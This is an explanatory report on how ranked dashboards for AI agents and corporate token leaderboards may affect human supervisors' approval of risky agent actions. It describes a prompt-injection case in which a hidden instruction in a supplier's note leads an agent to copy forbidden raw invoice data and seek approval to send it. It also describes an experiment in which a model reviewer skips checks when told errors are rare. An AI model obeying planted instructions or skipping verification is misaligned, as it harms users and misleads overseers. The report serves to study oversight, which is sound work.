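# Comparative performance dashboards for AI agents and their effect on human supervisors

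## What is ranked, who supervises, and what counts as a risky action

A comparative dashboard shows several workers, teams or machines side by side on the same measures. One that ranks them is called a leaderboard. Sales floors and police departments have long used both, and organisations that deploy AI agents now build them for the agents and for the people who run them. These dashboards tend to track whatever is easy to count, such as tasks closed, code merged into a shared project, or tokens used (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes).

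Many of the people who appear on a comparative dashboard, or who look at it, also decide whether an agent may take an action that could do damage. Stopping the agent takes time, and a slower agent drops in the ranking. So there is reason to suspect that the comparison makes supervisors more willing to allow risky actions. Whether it does is an open question, and the terms "metrics" and "human oversight" are vague enough to confuse it.

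### AI agents and the people who supervise them

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. A workable one, from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling outside software or sending messages. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined nearly a million uses of such tools by its customers' agents. Almost half were in software engineering, while customer service, sales and finance each made up a few per cent at most.

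In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. They stress that the person using an agent is often also the person overseeing it. From here on, "operator" means the person who runs an agent and gets the credit for its output, and "supervisor" means the person who approves, reviews or answers for what it does. Someone in both roles benefits when the work goes through but also has a duty to stop it when necessary.

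An organisation can begin supervising an agent before it runs, either by confining it to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment from which it cannot reach other files or networks, or by writing rules that allow some kinds of action and forbid others. These limits need upkeep because each new capability has to be configured, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They can also leave many decisions open. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) let one group of participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for an agent. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left them to make most of the decisions later, one at a time.

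Most people picture supervision as approving single actions. The agent pauses, shows its next proposed action, and waits for a yes or a no. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the change. In new sessions on most individual and team plans, a second AI system checks each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. Human approval remains, but part of the supervisor's decision is now which mode to use.

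A supervisor can also let the agent run, watch, and interrupt when something looks wrong. Experienced users do this more often. In Anthropic's usage data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy rather than neglect. That may be right, though the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), which is closer to steering the work than to preventing harm.

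The last kind of supervision is review after the work is done, when someone reads the finished code, samples closed tickets or goes through the logs. This works well for mistakes that people can undo. Using Claude to classify the actions in its sample, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 in every million.

### What makes an action risky

An action counts as risky if it has a real chance of causing serious or irreversible harm, or if it falls outside the agent's rules or assigned task. Deleting a live customer database is risky in the first sense. Reading someone's bank records while booking a trip is risky in the second, even if it does no damage. Yan's experiment dealt with this second kind of risk. Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

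Supervisors often cannot tell that an action is risky from the action alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but approving the request would send the auditor data that the user ruled out. Short commands can hide risk in the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

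A false approval is approval of an action that the supervisor should have stopped. Because the supervisor may have seen no risk when approving the action, identifying false approvals requires a standard independent of the supervisor's own judgment.

### Measuring, setting a target, ranking and rewarding

When managers speak of "the metrics", they may mean measurement, a target, a ranking, or pay or status tied to results. If a shop uses agents to handle refund requests, logs how many tickets each one closes per hour, and has somebody check the log now and then, it is measuring. If it announces that it expects sixty tickets an hour, it has set a target. If it lists all the agents on a screen in order of speed, it has published a ranking. If it gives the top agent's operator a bonus, or praise at the Monday meeting, it has tied pay or status to the result.

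These four can occur separately. A firm can pay bonuses based on a ranking that nobody sees, or publish a ranking that doesn't affect anyone's pay. They also put different kinds of pressure on people. Everyone can meet a target and then stop worrying about it, but only one entry can be first, and the leader can lose that place without getting any worse. Most workplace dashboards combine several of the four, so it is hard to tell from a workplace alone which one changed people's behaviour. An experiment on bonuses is likewise fairly weak evidence about the effect of a bare list of names.

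What the dashboard compares also matters. A company may compare agents already in use to decide which should get more of the work. It may compare operators, in which case the supervisor may be ranked too, as on the internal leaderboards that some companies use to rank staff by token use. Or it may compare products before buying one, usually by their scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. The buyer has nothing to approve at that stage, so benchmark scores could affect later approvals only through the trust that the buyer or the buyer's staff carry over into daily work.

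### An invented dashboard for three refund agents

The dashboard below and all the figures used to discuss it are invented. Three agents answer refund requests for the same shop. Each works on one ticket at a time and needs a human supervisor's approval for larger refunds.

| Rank | Agent | Tickets closed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A | 72 |
| 2 | Agent B | 60 |
| 3 | Agent C | 48 |

The dashboard shows that Agent A gets through tickets 50% faster than Agent C. A supervisor can use these speeds to work out when a queue of 500 customers will clear. A sudden drop in one agent's speed probably means that something has broken.

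The dashboard leaves out wrongful refunds, meaning money paid to people who had no right to it. If each closed ticket saves the shop $4 in staff time and each wrongful refund costs it $80, an agent that pays out wrongly on more than 5% of its tickets loses money, and it loses more the faster it works. If the wrongful-refund rates are 6% for A, 2% for B and 1% for C, then A loses about $58 an hour while B makes $144 and C about $154, which is the reverse of the dashboard's ranking. If A's rate is also 1%, A makes about $230 an hour and is correctly ranked first, but the dashboard looks the same in both cases.

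Nor can the supervisor tell whether A drew the easy tickets, or how many customers with a good claim went away with nothing.

An agent's measured speed depends partly on how quickly its supervisor reviews risky actions. Suppose Agent B spends 45 seconds working on each ticket, and every fourth ticket waits another 60 seconds for approval. The average is 60 seconds per ticket, or 60 tickets an hour. If the supervisor cuts each review to 20 seconds, the average falls to 50 seconds and the rate rises to 72 tickets an hour. Agents A and B could therefore be identical software, with A ranked higher only because its supervisor reviews faster. A supervisor who wants to raise an agent's ranking can do so by shortening reviews, without improving the agent.

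Real dashboards can show more than this. But Mitchell and colleagues observe that agent developers largely measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput (work done per unit of time), and treat human oversight as separate from system quality. A dashboard built on the same measures will show speed but not how carefully actions were approved.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two well-known generalisations predict trouble for the refund dashboard. One is Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Takeda and Ueda cite the law to page 116 of the 1975 text. The Reserve Bank of Australia, in a bibliography of its research, traces it to a paper that the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote for the bank's July 1975 conference in Sydney. The paper dealt with the difficulties that followed a change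 in British monetary policy in 1971, and Goodhart (1984) reprinted it in *Problems of Monetary Management*. Goodhart (2006) gave the law in the same words in an article on the European Central Bank.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, Parker, Parsons and Azevedo credit this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997).

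The American psychologist Donald Campbell set out Campbell's law in the mid-1970s, in a paper on evaluating social programmes. He argued that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to track. One of his examples, an employment office, is close to the refund desk. When the office judged staff by the number of cases they handled, their interviews were quick and ineffective. Judging them by job placements led them to concentrate on the easiest cases.

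If Goodhart's law applies to the shop, tickets per hour may have been a fair guide to good service until people started using it to guide their decisions. If Campbell's law applies too, the refund decisions themselves will get worse. Both laws are good reasons to investigate, but neither specifies how large the effect will be or who will feel it, and Campbell admitted that most of the evidence was anecdotal.

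### Why a high approval rate proves little

Approval rates can rise after a leaderboard goes up even if supervisors have not become bolder, because the rate also depends on what share of requests are risky. Suppose a supervisor approves every safe request and 30% of risky ones. When one request in ten is risky, the overall approval rate is 93%. If the agent improves so that only one in fifty is risky, the rate rises to 98.6% with no change in the supervisor's behavior.

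Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Interventions would fall if the agent got better, but they would also fall if supervisors stopped paying attention, so the count alone does not show why they fell.

Anthropic's later finding that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests is ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic thinks the figure is high enough to suggest that many people approve by reflex, though it grants that most of the requests are probably harmless. It also notes that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they can evidently say no. But users have more reason to disagree with a plan, which involves choices about how to do a job, than with most routine commands.

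Counting false approvals is a better measure, but even that does not isolate willingness to take risks. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, on one of four approval screens. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. With a screen that quoted the user's original restriction and explained what the pending action would do, they approved 24.2%. The most likely explanation is that the second group could see what they were agreeing to. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%, so some extra caution may have played a part. If a study reports only unsafe approvals, readers cannot see this drop, and a supervisor who rejects every request gets a perfect score.

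### The missing experiment

Researchers could get direct evidence by recruiting people who supervise AI agents, giving them all the same queue of requests with known bad ones mixed in, and randomly assigning each person to see a throughput ranking or not. They would then compare the two groups' false approvals, legitimate approvals, and time spent on each decision. Adding groups who see the same numbers without the rank order, or the ranking with a bonus attached, would separate the effects of features that workplaces combine. Ideally, researchers would also ask supervisors how likely they thought harm was, because approving an action at an estimated 10% risk of harm is a different error from never noticing the danger.

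No published study appears to have done this as of early December 2026. Several have built most of the apparatus.

Yan's study is the closest to this report's topic, although its participants saw no ranking. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised the same simulated day under one of three arrangements: approving each action, leaving the review to a model, or setting standing rules. Those who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than those who approved each action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under the rules, a person had approved 133. Because the three arrangements differ in several ways, the result cannot be attributed to any one feature.

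Anthropic ran a much larger test. Partway through a coding session, the organisers replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command, and 910 of 1,053 paid testers approved it. Anthropic published the figure in support of its automated alternative, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the rate may not apply to people whose own work is at risk. The test does show that false approvals are common enough to measure, even without a leaderboard.

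*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who each oversaw six pieces of agent work, some sound, some with an obvious defect and some with a silent one. Advanced programmers resolved 57.1% of the silent defects and beginners 16.7%, though those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An experiment on rankings would therefore have to balance its groups for skill in the underlying work. It would also need many participants. With 20 people per screen, Hossain and colleagues could not rule out chance as the explanation for a gap of about eight points in unsafe approvals between their two most informative screens.

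Adding a ranking to Yan's simulated day would take little more than an extra panel on the screen, but getting participants to care about it would be harder. A volunteer in a short online session has no colleagues to overtake and no upcoming appraisal. Even if the panel had no effect there, it might have one in an office where people know those ranked above them.

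## What company dashboards for AI count and how staff responded

In 2026 several large companies ranked staff by how much AI they used, and employees knew who ranked above them. No company ran its ranking as an experiment, and most of what outsiders know comes from reporters who spoke to unnamed employees. These cases are still the closest thing to field evidence on comparative dashboards for people who run AI agents.

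### What the dashboards count

The simplest dashboards count users. In a product demonstration by Jellyfish (2026), which sells analytics software to engineering managers, a manager asks which AI tool the organisation uses most and gets a table of daily active users for Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and other coding assistants. Disney's "AI Adoption Dashboard" also counts requests and tokens, and lets users unlock milestones and streaks, according to WDWNT's *One Disney Employee Used AI Chatbot 51,000 Times a Day* (2026).

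Microsoft's internal dashboards track tokens and the share of code written by AI, according to an engineer there who spoke to Gergely for *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Salesforce displays each person's spending in dollars. Amazon has at times tracked tokens, adoption of AI tools, and the number of code changes and code reviews, according to *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to the company's engineers (Terkowitz, 2026).

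The count of code reviews comes closest of these fields to measuring human oversight, but it rewards shorter reviews, as does the speed ranking of the refund agents.

None of these descriptions includes a field for false approvals or for actions that broke a rule. Rule-breaking should be fairly easy to count wherever software already blocks forbidden actions, but false approvals are harder to count because somebody has to go back and find them. Analytics platforms hold some evidence of how people review, however. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, drew on 300 million work events from 718 firms and could measure how long code reviews took, how many comments they received and what share of updates needed revision.

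### Meta's "Claudeonomics"

A Meta employee built the best-known ranking and put it on the company intranet under the name "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude. It tracked the tokens used by more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026, *Meta just killed a dashboard that let employees compete*). Over 30 days, employees used more than 60 trillion tokens, and the top user accounted for 281 billion.

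Cost estimates vary widely with the assumed token price. At $5 per million tokens, Munis estimates that the top user's usage cost more than $1.4 million. Gergely estimates that the whole company's usage would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and guesses that discounts could reduce this to somewhere above $100 million. At Munis's rate, the company's 60 trillion tokens would cost about $300 million. Nobody outside Meta knows the actual bill or how much of it paid for useful work.

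Nobody has reported that a place on the list affected anyone's pay, but staff had other reasons to be seen using AI. Meta's head of personnel had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and in January the company changed its review system to offer the highest performers bonuses of 200% or more.

The news site The Information revealed the ranking on 6 April, and it was gone within two days. The closing notice cited data from the dashboard "being shared externally" and did not mention waste. Meta also reportedly has a separate, official dashboard of token use for software engineers. One long-serving engineer told Gergely that higher usage may have been the real aim, because records of agents at work can help to train Meta's next coding model. If this one engineer's suspicion is right, Meta wanted the behaviour that outsiders saw as a failure of the ranking.

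### Amazon's target and KiroRank

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began tracking token use on internal leaderboards, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. "Tokenmaxxing" is slang for using as many tokens as possible, whether or not the work requires them. One leaderboard, KiroRank, scored staff on their activity in Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant. It included badges and was visible across the company.

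In May the Financial Times reported that employees were giving agents trivial tasks to climb the ranking. According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon said that usage statistics would not enter performance evaluations, but several employees told the newspaper they believed managers were watching the numbers anyway. An employee quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) began inflating their score after hearing in a performance review that they did not use AI enough. This suggests that the employees had some grounds for their belief, since AI use could come up in a review even if the ranking had no formal weight there.

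Amazon closed KiroRank at the end of May, telling staff that the ranking had served its purpose because they had now widely adopted the tools. A spokesperson told the press that it was an employees' beta project, had never been "a formal or approved tool", and that Amazon does not require teams to use AI or treat usage as a performance metric. This can be consistent with an 80% target if the target applied to the whole company, but individual developers may not have felt the difference. Staff who spoke to 404 Media suspected that the real reasons for the closure were cheating and cost. Amazon's senior vice-president Dave Treadwell seemed to have similar concerns when he asked employees not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", in a message quoted by HR Brew.

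By October, Amazon's engineering leaders were openly criticizing such counts. In the memo, Terkowitz calls token and throughput metrics "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters, and warns that using them as targets could raise costs and make software needlessly complex. The memo does not mention weaker review as a risk.

### Microsoft, Salesforce, JPMorgan and Disney

Microsoft has had a token leaderboard since January 2026. Gergely found some of the company's most senior engineers in the top five and vice-presidents in the top twenty, although the vice-presidents rarely write code and spend much of the day in meetings. The engineer who described the dashboards was fairly new to the company and worried about job security. This person did not want to rank among the top users, but inflated their usage to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". By August the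 company was trying to limit spending, after one employee ran up a $28,000 bill in 28 days (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month*).

At Salesforce, a small program on each engineer's computer showed their spending on AI tools next to the minimum the company expected, at one point $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. A separate web page let anyone look up a colleague's spending. Engineers responded by aiming to spend slightly more than the average. If enough people do that, the average rises, and they have to spend more to stay above it.

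Salesforce also ranks teams by how many of their members have earned badges for AI training, and viewers can "click to see who" has not. In 404 Media's *Salesforce’s Internal AI Leaderboard Has Teams Competing for Little Trophies*, a company spokesperson says that the boards are not meant to encourage competition and are not connected to performance. An employee says that everyone expects AI use to affect ratings, if it doesn't already. Displaying a measure on a dashboard does not guarantee that it will rise. Only about 30% of staff had earned the lowest badge, and use of Salesforce's own agent product had dropped by more than 60% in several teams.

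JPMorgan went further than most companies in making AI use part of the job. In March, it had a policy covering roughly 65,000 engineers and technologists, under which its systems sorted staff into "light" and "heavy" users and usage could influence performance reviews, according to AI News' *JPMorgan begins tracking how employees use AI at work* (2026). By July, the bank was advising employees to think twice before using AI, according to PYMNTS's report on the bank's earnings call, *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026).

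Disney's dashboard covered about 4,800 product and technology staff. Its heaviest Claude user made about 460,600 requests in nine working days in April. A person familiar with the company's strategy said the dashboard was meant to help people use AI efficiently, not to encourage high use, according to *Disney Wants Tech Staffers to Move Fast With AI Without ‘Tokenmaxxing’* (2026). Some managers nonetheless sent check-in messages to engineers who used no AI.

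High usage became less fashionable over the summer, mainly because of its cost. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) describes new caps on employees' AI use at Meta, Uber and AT&T. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports costs rising without a matching gain in productivity. These companies did not cite harm done by an agent among their reasons for closing their rankings or discouraging heavy use.

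### How staff raised their counts

A token count goes up whenever a model reads or writes, whether or not anyone uses the result, so inflating it takes no technical skill. The Microsoft engineer did real work in the way that used the most tokens. Instead of looking something up in the documentation, they asked an AI system to read it and report back, which by their own account took ten times as long. They also gave the agent jobs that they could have done faster by hand, and it failed at them.

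Some engineers raised the count further by inventing work. The same engineer asked AI for prototypes of features they never intended to build, prompted a few more times, and threw everything away. Engineers at Salesforce asked for whole products unrelated to their jobs.

Employees could then take themselves out of the process. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that some left agents running for hours. The Amazon employee who had heard the complaint in a review said that workers could automate their prompts, and called improving the technique "the most fun I've had at work". Disney's heaviest user, who may have had a legitimate project, gives an idea of the scale that automation allows. The user made about 51,000 requests a day, an average of one every 1.7 seconds around the clock, which is too fast for anyone to read the replies.

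Some staff at Meta and Amazon wanted the top places and the titles, but the Microsoft engineer and many at Salesforce seem to have wanted only to avoid standing out at the bottom as poor users of AI. A target or a visible average can create that worry even without a ranking. A dashboard can therefore affect more than the few people competing for first place.

### The case for ranking AI use

In an interview with Roytburg (2026) for *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, argues that people tend to stick with the way they already work and that most will not try something new without an incentive, which gave companies a reason to push. Luria thinks AI tools are very powerful, but he thought Amazon's ranking sounded unhealthy. A public list can speed up learning by showing beginners whom to copy. *Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee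 ‘Tokenmaxxing’* (2026) quotes Amazon's spokesperson defending its approach along these lines, as a way of "sharing best practices".

Shopify is the best example of a token leaderboard working well. The online-shopping company built what may have been the first one in 2025, when many developers were still unsure whether AI tools were any good. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, talked to the biggest spenders about what they were doing, which would have made inflated usage awkward to explain. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. If a person's spending jumps within a day, Shopify also cuts off their access until they confirm that they meant it. The cut-off has caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's own systems. Most of this account comes from Thawar, who has an interest in the scheme's success.

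Terkowitz claims more generally that measures such as token use "correlate well with the outputs that matter" at Amazon, partly because the teams that adopted AI most eagerly now deliver more. This is plausible, since Chen and Stratton found that AI coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity. They used the different dates at which firms adopted them to separate the tools' effect from other trends. But a correlation between tokens and output is not evidence that a ranking improves output. Strong teams may have started earlier, and the correlation will weaken if people begin to use tokens for show, an example of Goodhart's law.

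Jake Paul, an analyst at the research firm Kyle and Co, argues in an article by SHRM, a professional body for human-resources managers, that companies should not judge AI adoption and performance in the same way. Whether staff use AI at all is a question of adoption, while tokens per quarter is a measure of performance. A leaderboard could be a reasonable way to get people started but a poor way to judge them a year later. Paul still expects many firms to start using volume to judge performance, by adding "AI fluency" to performance reviews and basing it on some measure of how much staff use AI.

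### Outages linked to AI-assisted changes

Pressure to use AI might lead to more breakdowns if it makes engineers less careful. Amazon's retail site had four severe incidents in a single week in early March 2026, including a six-hour failure that stopped shoppers from checking out. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Fortune (2026), an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but the reference was later missing.

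According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that the cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate advice, not faulty code written by AI. If Amazon is right, the incident is closer to a failure of supervision than a coding error would be, because the engineer could have questioned the advice but followed it. Tom's Hardware also reported that senior engineers would now have to approve AI-assisted changes, though Amazon disputes this.

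None of these reports connects the outages to a leaderboard. The timing does not support a connection either, since Amazon started ranking token use in 2026 and the pattern described in the internal document began the year before. Amazon was already urging engineers to use AI, so that broader pressure could have contributed.

A Meta developer told Gergely that careless AI-generated code seemed to have caused some of the company's serious incidents. The developer thought it was almost as if the person responsible cared more about producing a lot of code than about quality. This is the closest anyone comes to linking the incidents to Claudeonomics, but the developer was guessing at a colleague's motive and did not say that the colleague was trying to climb the rankings.

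Outages also happen without AI. Microsoft's Outlook and Teams failed on 13 November 2026, and the company said AI agents had nothing to do with it. Woodruff (2026) warns about unreviewed AI code in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, but still accepts this and traces the failure to a faulty fix that had been in live systems unnoticed since July. To show that AI-assisted changes cause more failures, a company would have to publish failure rates for changes made with and without AI, for work of similar difficulty.

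### Inflated activity and tolerance of risk

There is good evidence that staff inflated their AI use. It comes from several companies, and some of it from people describing their own conduct. There is far less evidence that staff became more willing to approve risky actions. Nobody tested which actions ranked employees approved, or compared them with colleagues who saw no ranking.

Much of the padding was probably harmless apart from the cost. Deleted prototypes never reach customers, and an AI system that summarises documentation changes nothing. A token ranking can also reward caution, because engineers use more tokens when they have a second agent check the first one's work.

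Pointless work is riskier when the agent doing it can affect real systems. Amazon employees padded their counts with MeshClaw, an in-house tool whose agents can sort email and trigger code deployments. An agent working for hours on a made-up task takes many actions that nobody has much reason to check. Even if very few of those actions are irreversible, the number of dangerous ones could rise without any supervisor becoming more tolerant of risk. An agent also uses no tokens while it waits for permission, so employees trying to raise their counts overnight have a reason to turn off permission requests. There are no reports of staff doing so for that purpose.

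Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of updates for revision. Reviewers may have become more careful, or they may have found more to object to in the code. Some of the extra time may have been spent waiting. The results suggest that review did not become laxer at the average firm, but they are averages over hundreds of firms and do not separate those that ranked their staff from those that did not.

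After closing KiroRank, Amazon turned to "normalised deployments", according to LatestLY's *Amazon AI Leaderboard Shut Down*. A deployment puts changed software into use, so counting deployments measures finished work better than counting tokens does. The deployment count also depends more on approval. An engineer can use more tokens without anyone's consent, but where changes need review before they go live, reviewers can raise the count by approving them sooner.

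## How a ranking can change the decision to approve

How much a ranking sways supervisors towards approval depends on what else they stand to gain or lose. The illustrative model below combines those gains and losses in one formula. All its numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has measured these quantities for people who supervise AI agents.

### The approval threshold

Suppose an agent asks to take an action that has a probability p of causing harm. If the supervisor approves, the task gets finished, which is worth b to the supervisor in credit or in a shorter queue. On a ranked dashboard it also helps the supervisor's position, and r is the value of that help. If harm follows, the loss is L, and the supervisor expects to bear a share s of it, perhaps as blame or as the job of cleaning up. Refusing brings neither gain nor loss. Approval is then worth b + r − psL to the supervisor, which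 is positive whenever p is below the approval threshold:

p* = (b + r) / (sL)

Suppose b is 10, L is 10,000 and s is 10%, so sL is 1,000. With no ranking, r is zero and the threshold is 1%. If a ranking adds 20 to the value of each finished task, the threshold rises to 3%.

Now suppose that 1,000 requests arrive, most of them nearly harmless.

| Requests | Risk of harm in each | Expected harms if approved | Without ranking | With ranking |
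|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.1% | 0.9 | Approve | Approve |
| 80 | 2% | 1.6 | Refuse | Approve |
| 20 | 10% | 2.0 | Refuse | Refuse |

Approvals rise 9%, from 900 to 980, while expected harms rise 178%, from 0.9 to 2.5. Harm grows faster because the supervisor was already approving the safest requests, so the requests added by a higher threshold are riskier than any approved before. A manager who tracks only throughput would see a modest improvement and miss the rise in expected harms.

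Whether the organisation should mind the extra approvals depends on how much it values a finished task. If that value is 100, its threshold is 100 divided by 10,000, or 1%, and the unranked supervisor was already deciding as it would want. The 80 extra approvals then produce 8,000 in value but add 16,000 in expected harm. If a finished task is worth more than 200, the organisation would want the 2% requests approved, and the ranking would correct the supervisor's excessive caution.

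The value of r also differs between supervisors. A supervisor who is far ahead of the others or far behind them gains little from one more task. If all supervisors raise their thresholds together, their ranks may not change, but each of them will cause more harm.

### The choice to inspect

A supervisor can also check a request more closely before deciding. A check that catches a share d of harms saves p·d·sL on average. If the supervisor would otherwise approve the request, the check is worth making when this saving exceeds its cost, c.

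The ranked supervisor, who would approve a request with a 2% chance of harm, can first run a check that catches half of all harms. The check reduces the expected loss by 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10. If c, the burden of the check in time and effort, is 5, the supervisor runs it. A ranking by volume raises c, because the supervisor could spend the same minutes on another approval. If c rises to 15, the supervisor skips the check. With checks, the 80 requests at this risk level would cause 0.8 expected harms, and the whole queue would cause 1.7. Without checks, the total for the queue is 2.5.

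Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, test first, or do neither. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two probabilities of disease between which testing is worthwhile. For the ranked supervisor, checking can also be worthwhile in a middle range of risk. If a check carries a penalty of 5, and the credit lost on tasks it stops is included, the supervisor approves without checking when the risk is below about 1.0%, checks when it is between 1.0% and 4.9%, and refuses when it is higher. If the penalty is 15, checking is never worthwhile, and the supervisor approves below 3% and refuses above it.

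Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derived the same kind of inspection rule for people who review AI drafts. In their model, time spent on one draft delays all the others, so checking causes more delay when the queue is busier. In one calculation, making risky drafts more common increased the reviewers' workload and raised the risk at which a draft was worth checking from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers therefore approved more drafts without checking them, even though the drafts had become riskier overall. This result is theoretical, and the model's reviewers try to keep the whole queue moving rather than outperform their colleagues. A ranking would give them another, personal reason to hurry.

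There is some evidence that, as expected, people engage more with checking AI output when checking takes less effort or when the consequences of an error are more salient. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which participants behaved this way.

### Tolerance, attention and confidence

A ranking can lead to false approvals by making supervisors more tolerant of risk (r rises), less attentive (c rises), or overconfident, so that they estimate p below its true value. For example, a supervisor who sees an agent at the top of a speed ranking may assume that it is also the most reliable, though the ranking doesn't measure harm.

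Suppose a supervisor with no interest in rank believes that the 2% requests carry a risk of only 0.5%. That is below the ordinary 1% threshold, so the supervisor approves all 80 and expected harms reach 2.5, as they did when r was 20. The supervisor also values a check at 2.5 instead of 10, and so skips it even at a cost of 5. The supervisor may be slow to discover the mistake, because there is about a 20% chance that 80 such approvals cause no harm, which would look like proof that the agent was safe.

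Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this route by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs. Each brief had nine figures that the model could look up, and 30% of the drafts contained one wrong figure. When Lijo told the model the true error rate, it checked everything and no errors got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer checks per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The model corrected the error every time it checked a line that exposed it, so every failure came from not checking. Warning the model to treat the stated record as unverified did little good. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the record unverified and then checked nothing.

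The reviewer was largely following the arithmetic in its instructions, which counted a check as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. With those figures, checking everything saves time only if the error rate is above 4.5%. People may be less consistent, and Lijo did not test any. The experiment also did not include a ranking, so it shows how false confidence can affect checking but not whether a dashboard would create that confidence.

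### Telling the routes apart

Signal detection theory analyses yes-or-no judgments by separately measuring how well people can tell bad cases from good ones (sensitivity) and how much evidence they need before they object (the criterion). Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used it in *Beyond Accuracy* to study five language models that audited restaurant recommendations. The models caught almost every planted error, whatever account of the work came with the recommendation. But as that account became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Its criterion had moved, in this case towards caution, though it was no worse at spotting errors.

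*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that in AI-assisted decisions, a change in the criterion can leave overall accuracy unchanged. If a ranking makes supervisors approve more requests, both good and bad, their share of correct decisions may stay the same while the damage from bad approvals grows.

A supervisor who pays less attention should have lower sensitivity, because they see less of what distinguishes a bad request. Greater tolerance should shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. Misplaced confidence can also shift the criterion, so error rates alone cannot distinguish it from greater tolerance. To tell them apart, researchers would need the supervisors' own risk estimates, as in the experiment proposed earlier, and a record of how they inspect each request.

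| Route | What to look for | Change that should undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Greater tolerance | The supervisor approves at a higher estimated risk, with estimates as accurate as before | Removing the value of rank, while leaving information and checking time alone |
| Less attention | The supervisor opens fewer files or spends less time, and is worse at telling bad requests from good | Making checks quicker, or giving time for them that does not count against the ranking |
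| Misplaced confidence | The supervisor's estimates are too low, but the highest estimated risk approved is unchanged | Giving the supervisor the true risk |

Supervisors may check less because they are overconfident or because they want to save time, so the time they spend checking is not enough on its own to show which is the cause. One can also lead to the other. A supervisor who skips checks to save time will find fewer problems, and may then conclude that the agent has few.

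### What happened when banks paid for volume

The closest human test of the model comes from lending. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper recruited 206 loan officers from Indian banks to judge real past applications whose outcomes the researchers knew. Under the baseline scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, 10 for declining a loan, and nothing for approving one that defaulted. Other officers received a bonus for every loan they approved, whether or not it was repaid.

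The volume bonus raised the approval rate from 71% to about 79%. Officers on the bonus also gave the loans better risk ratings, although the ratings had no effect on their pay. They did not read significantly fewer sections of each file, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful drop.

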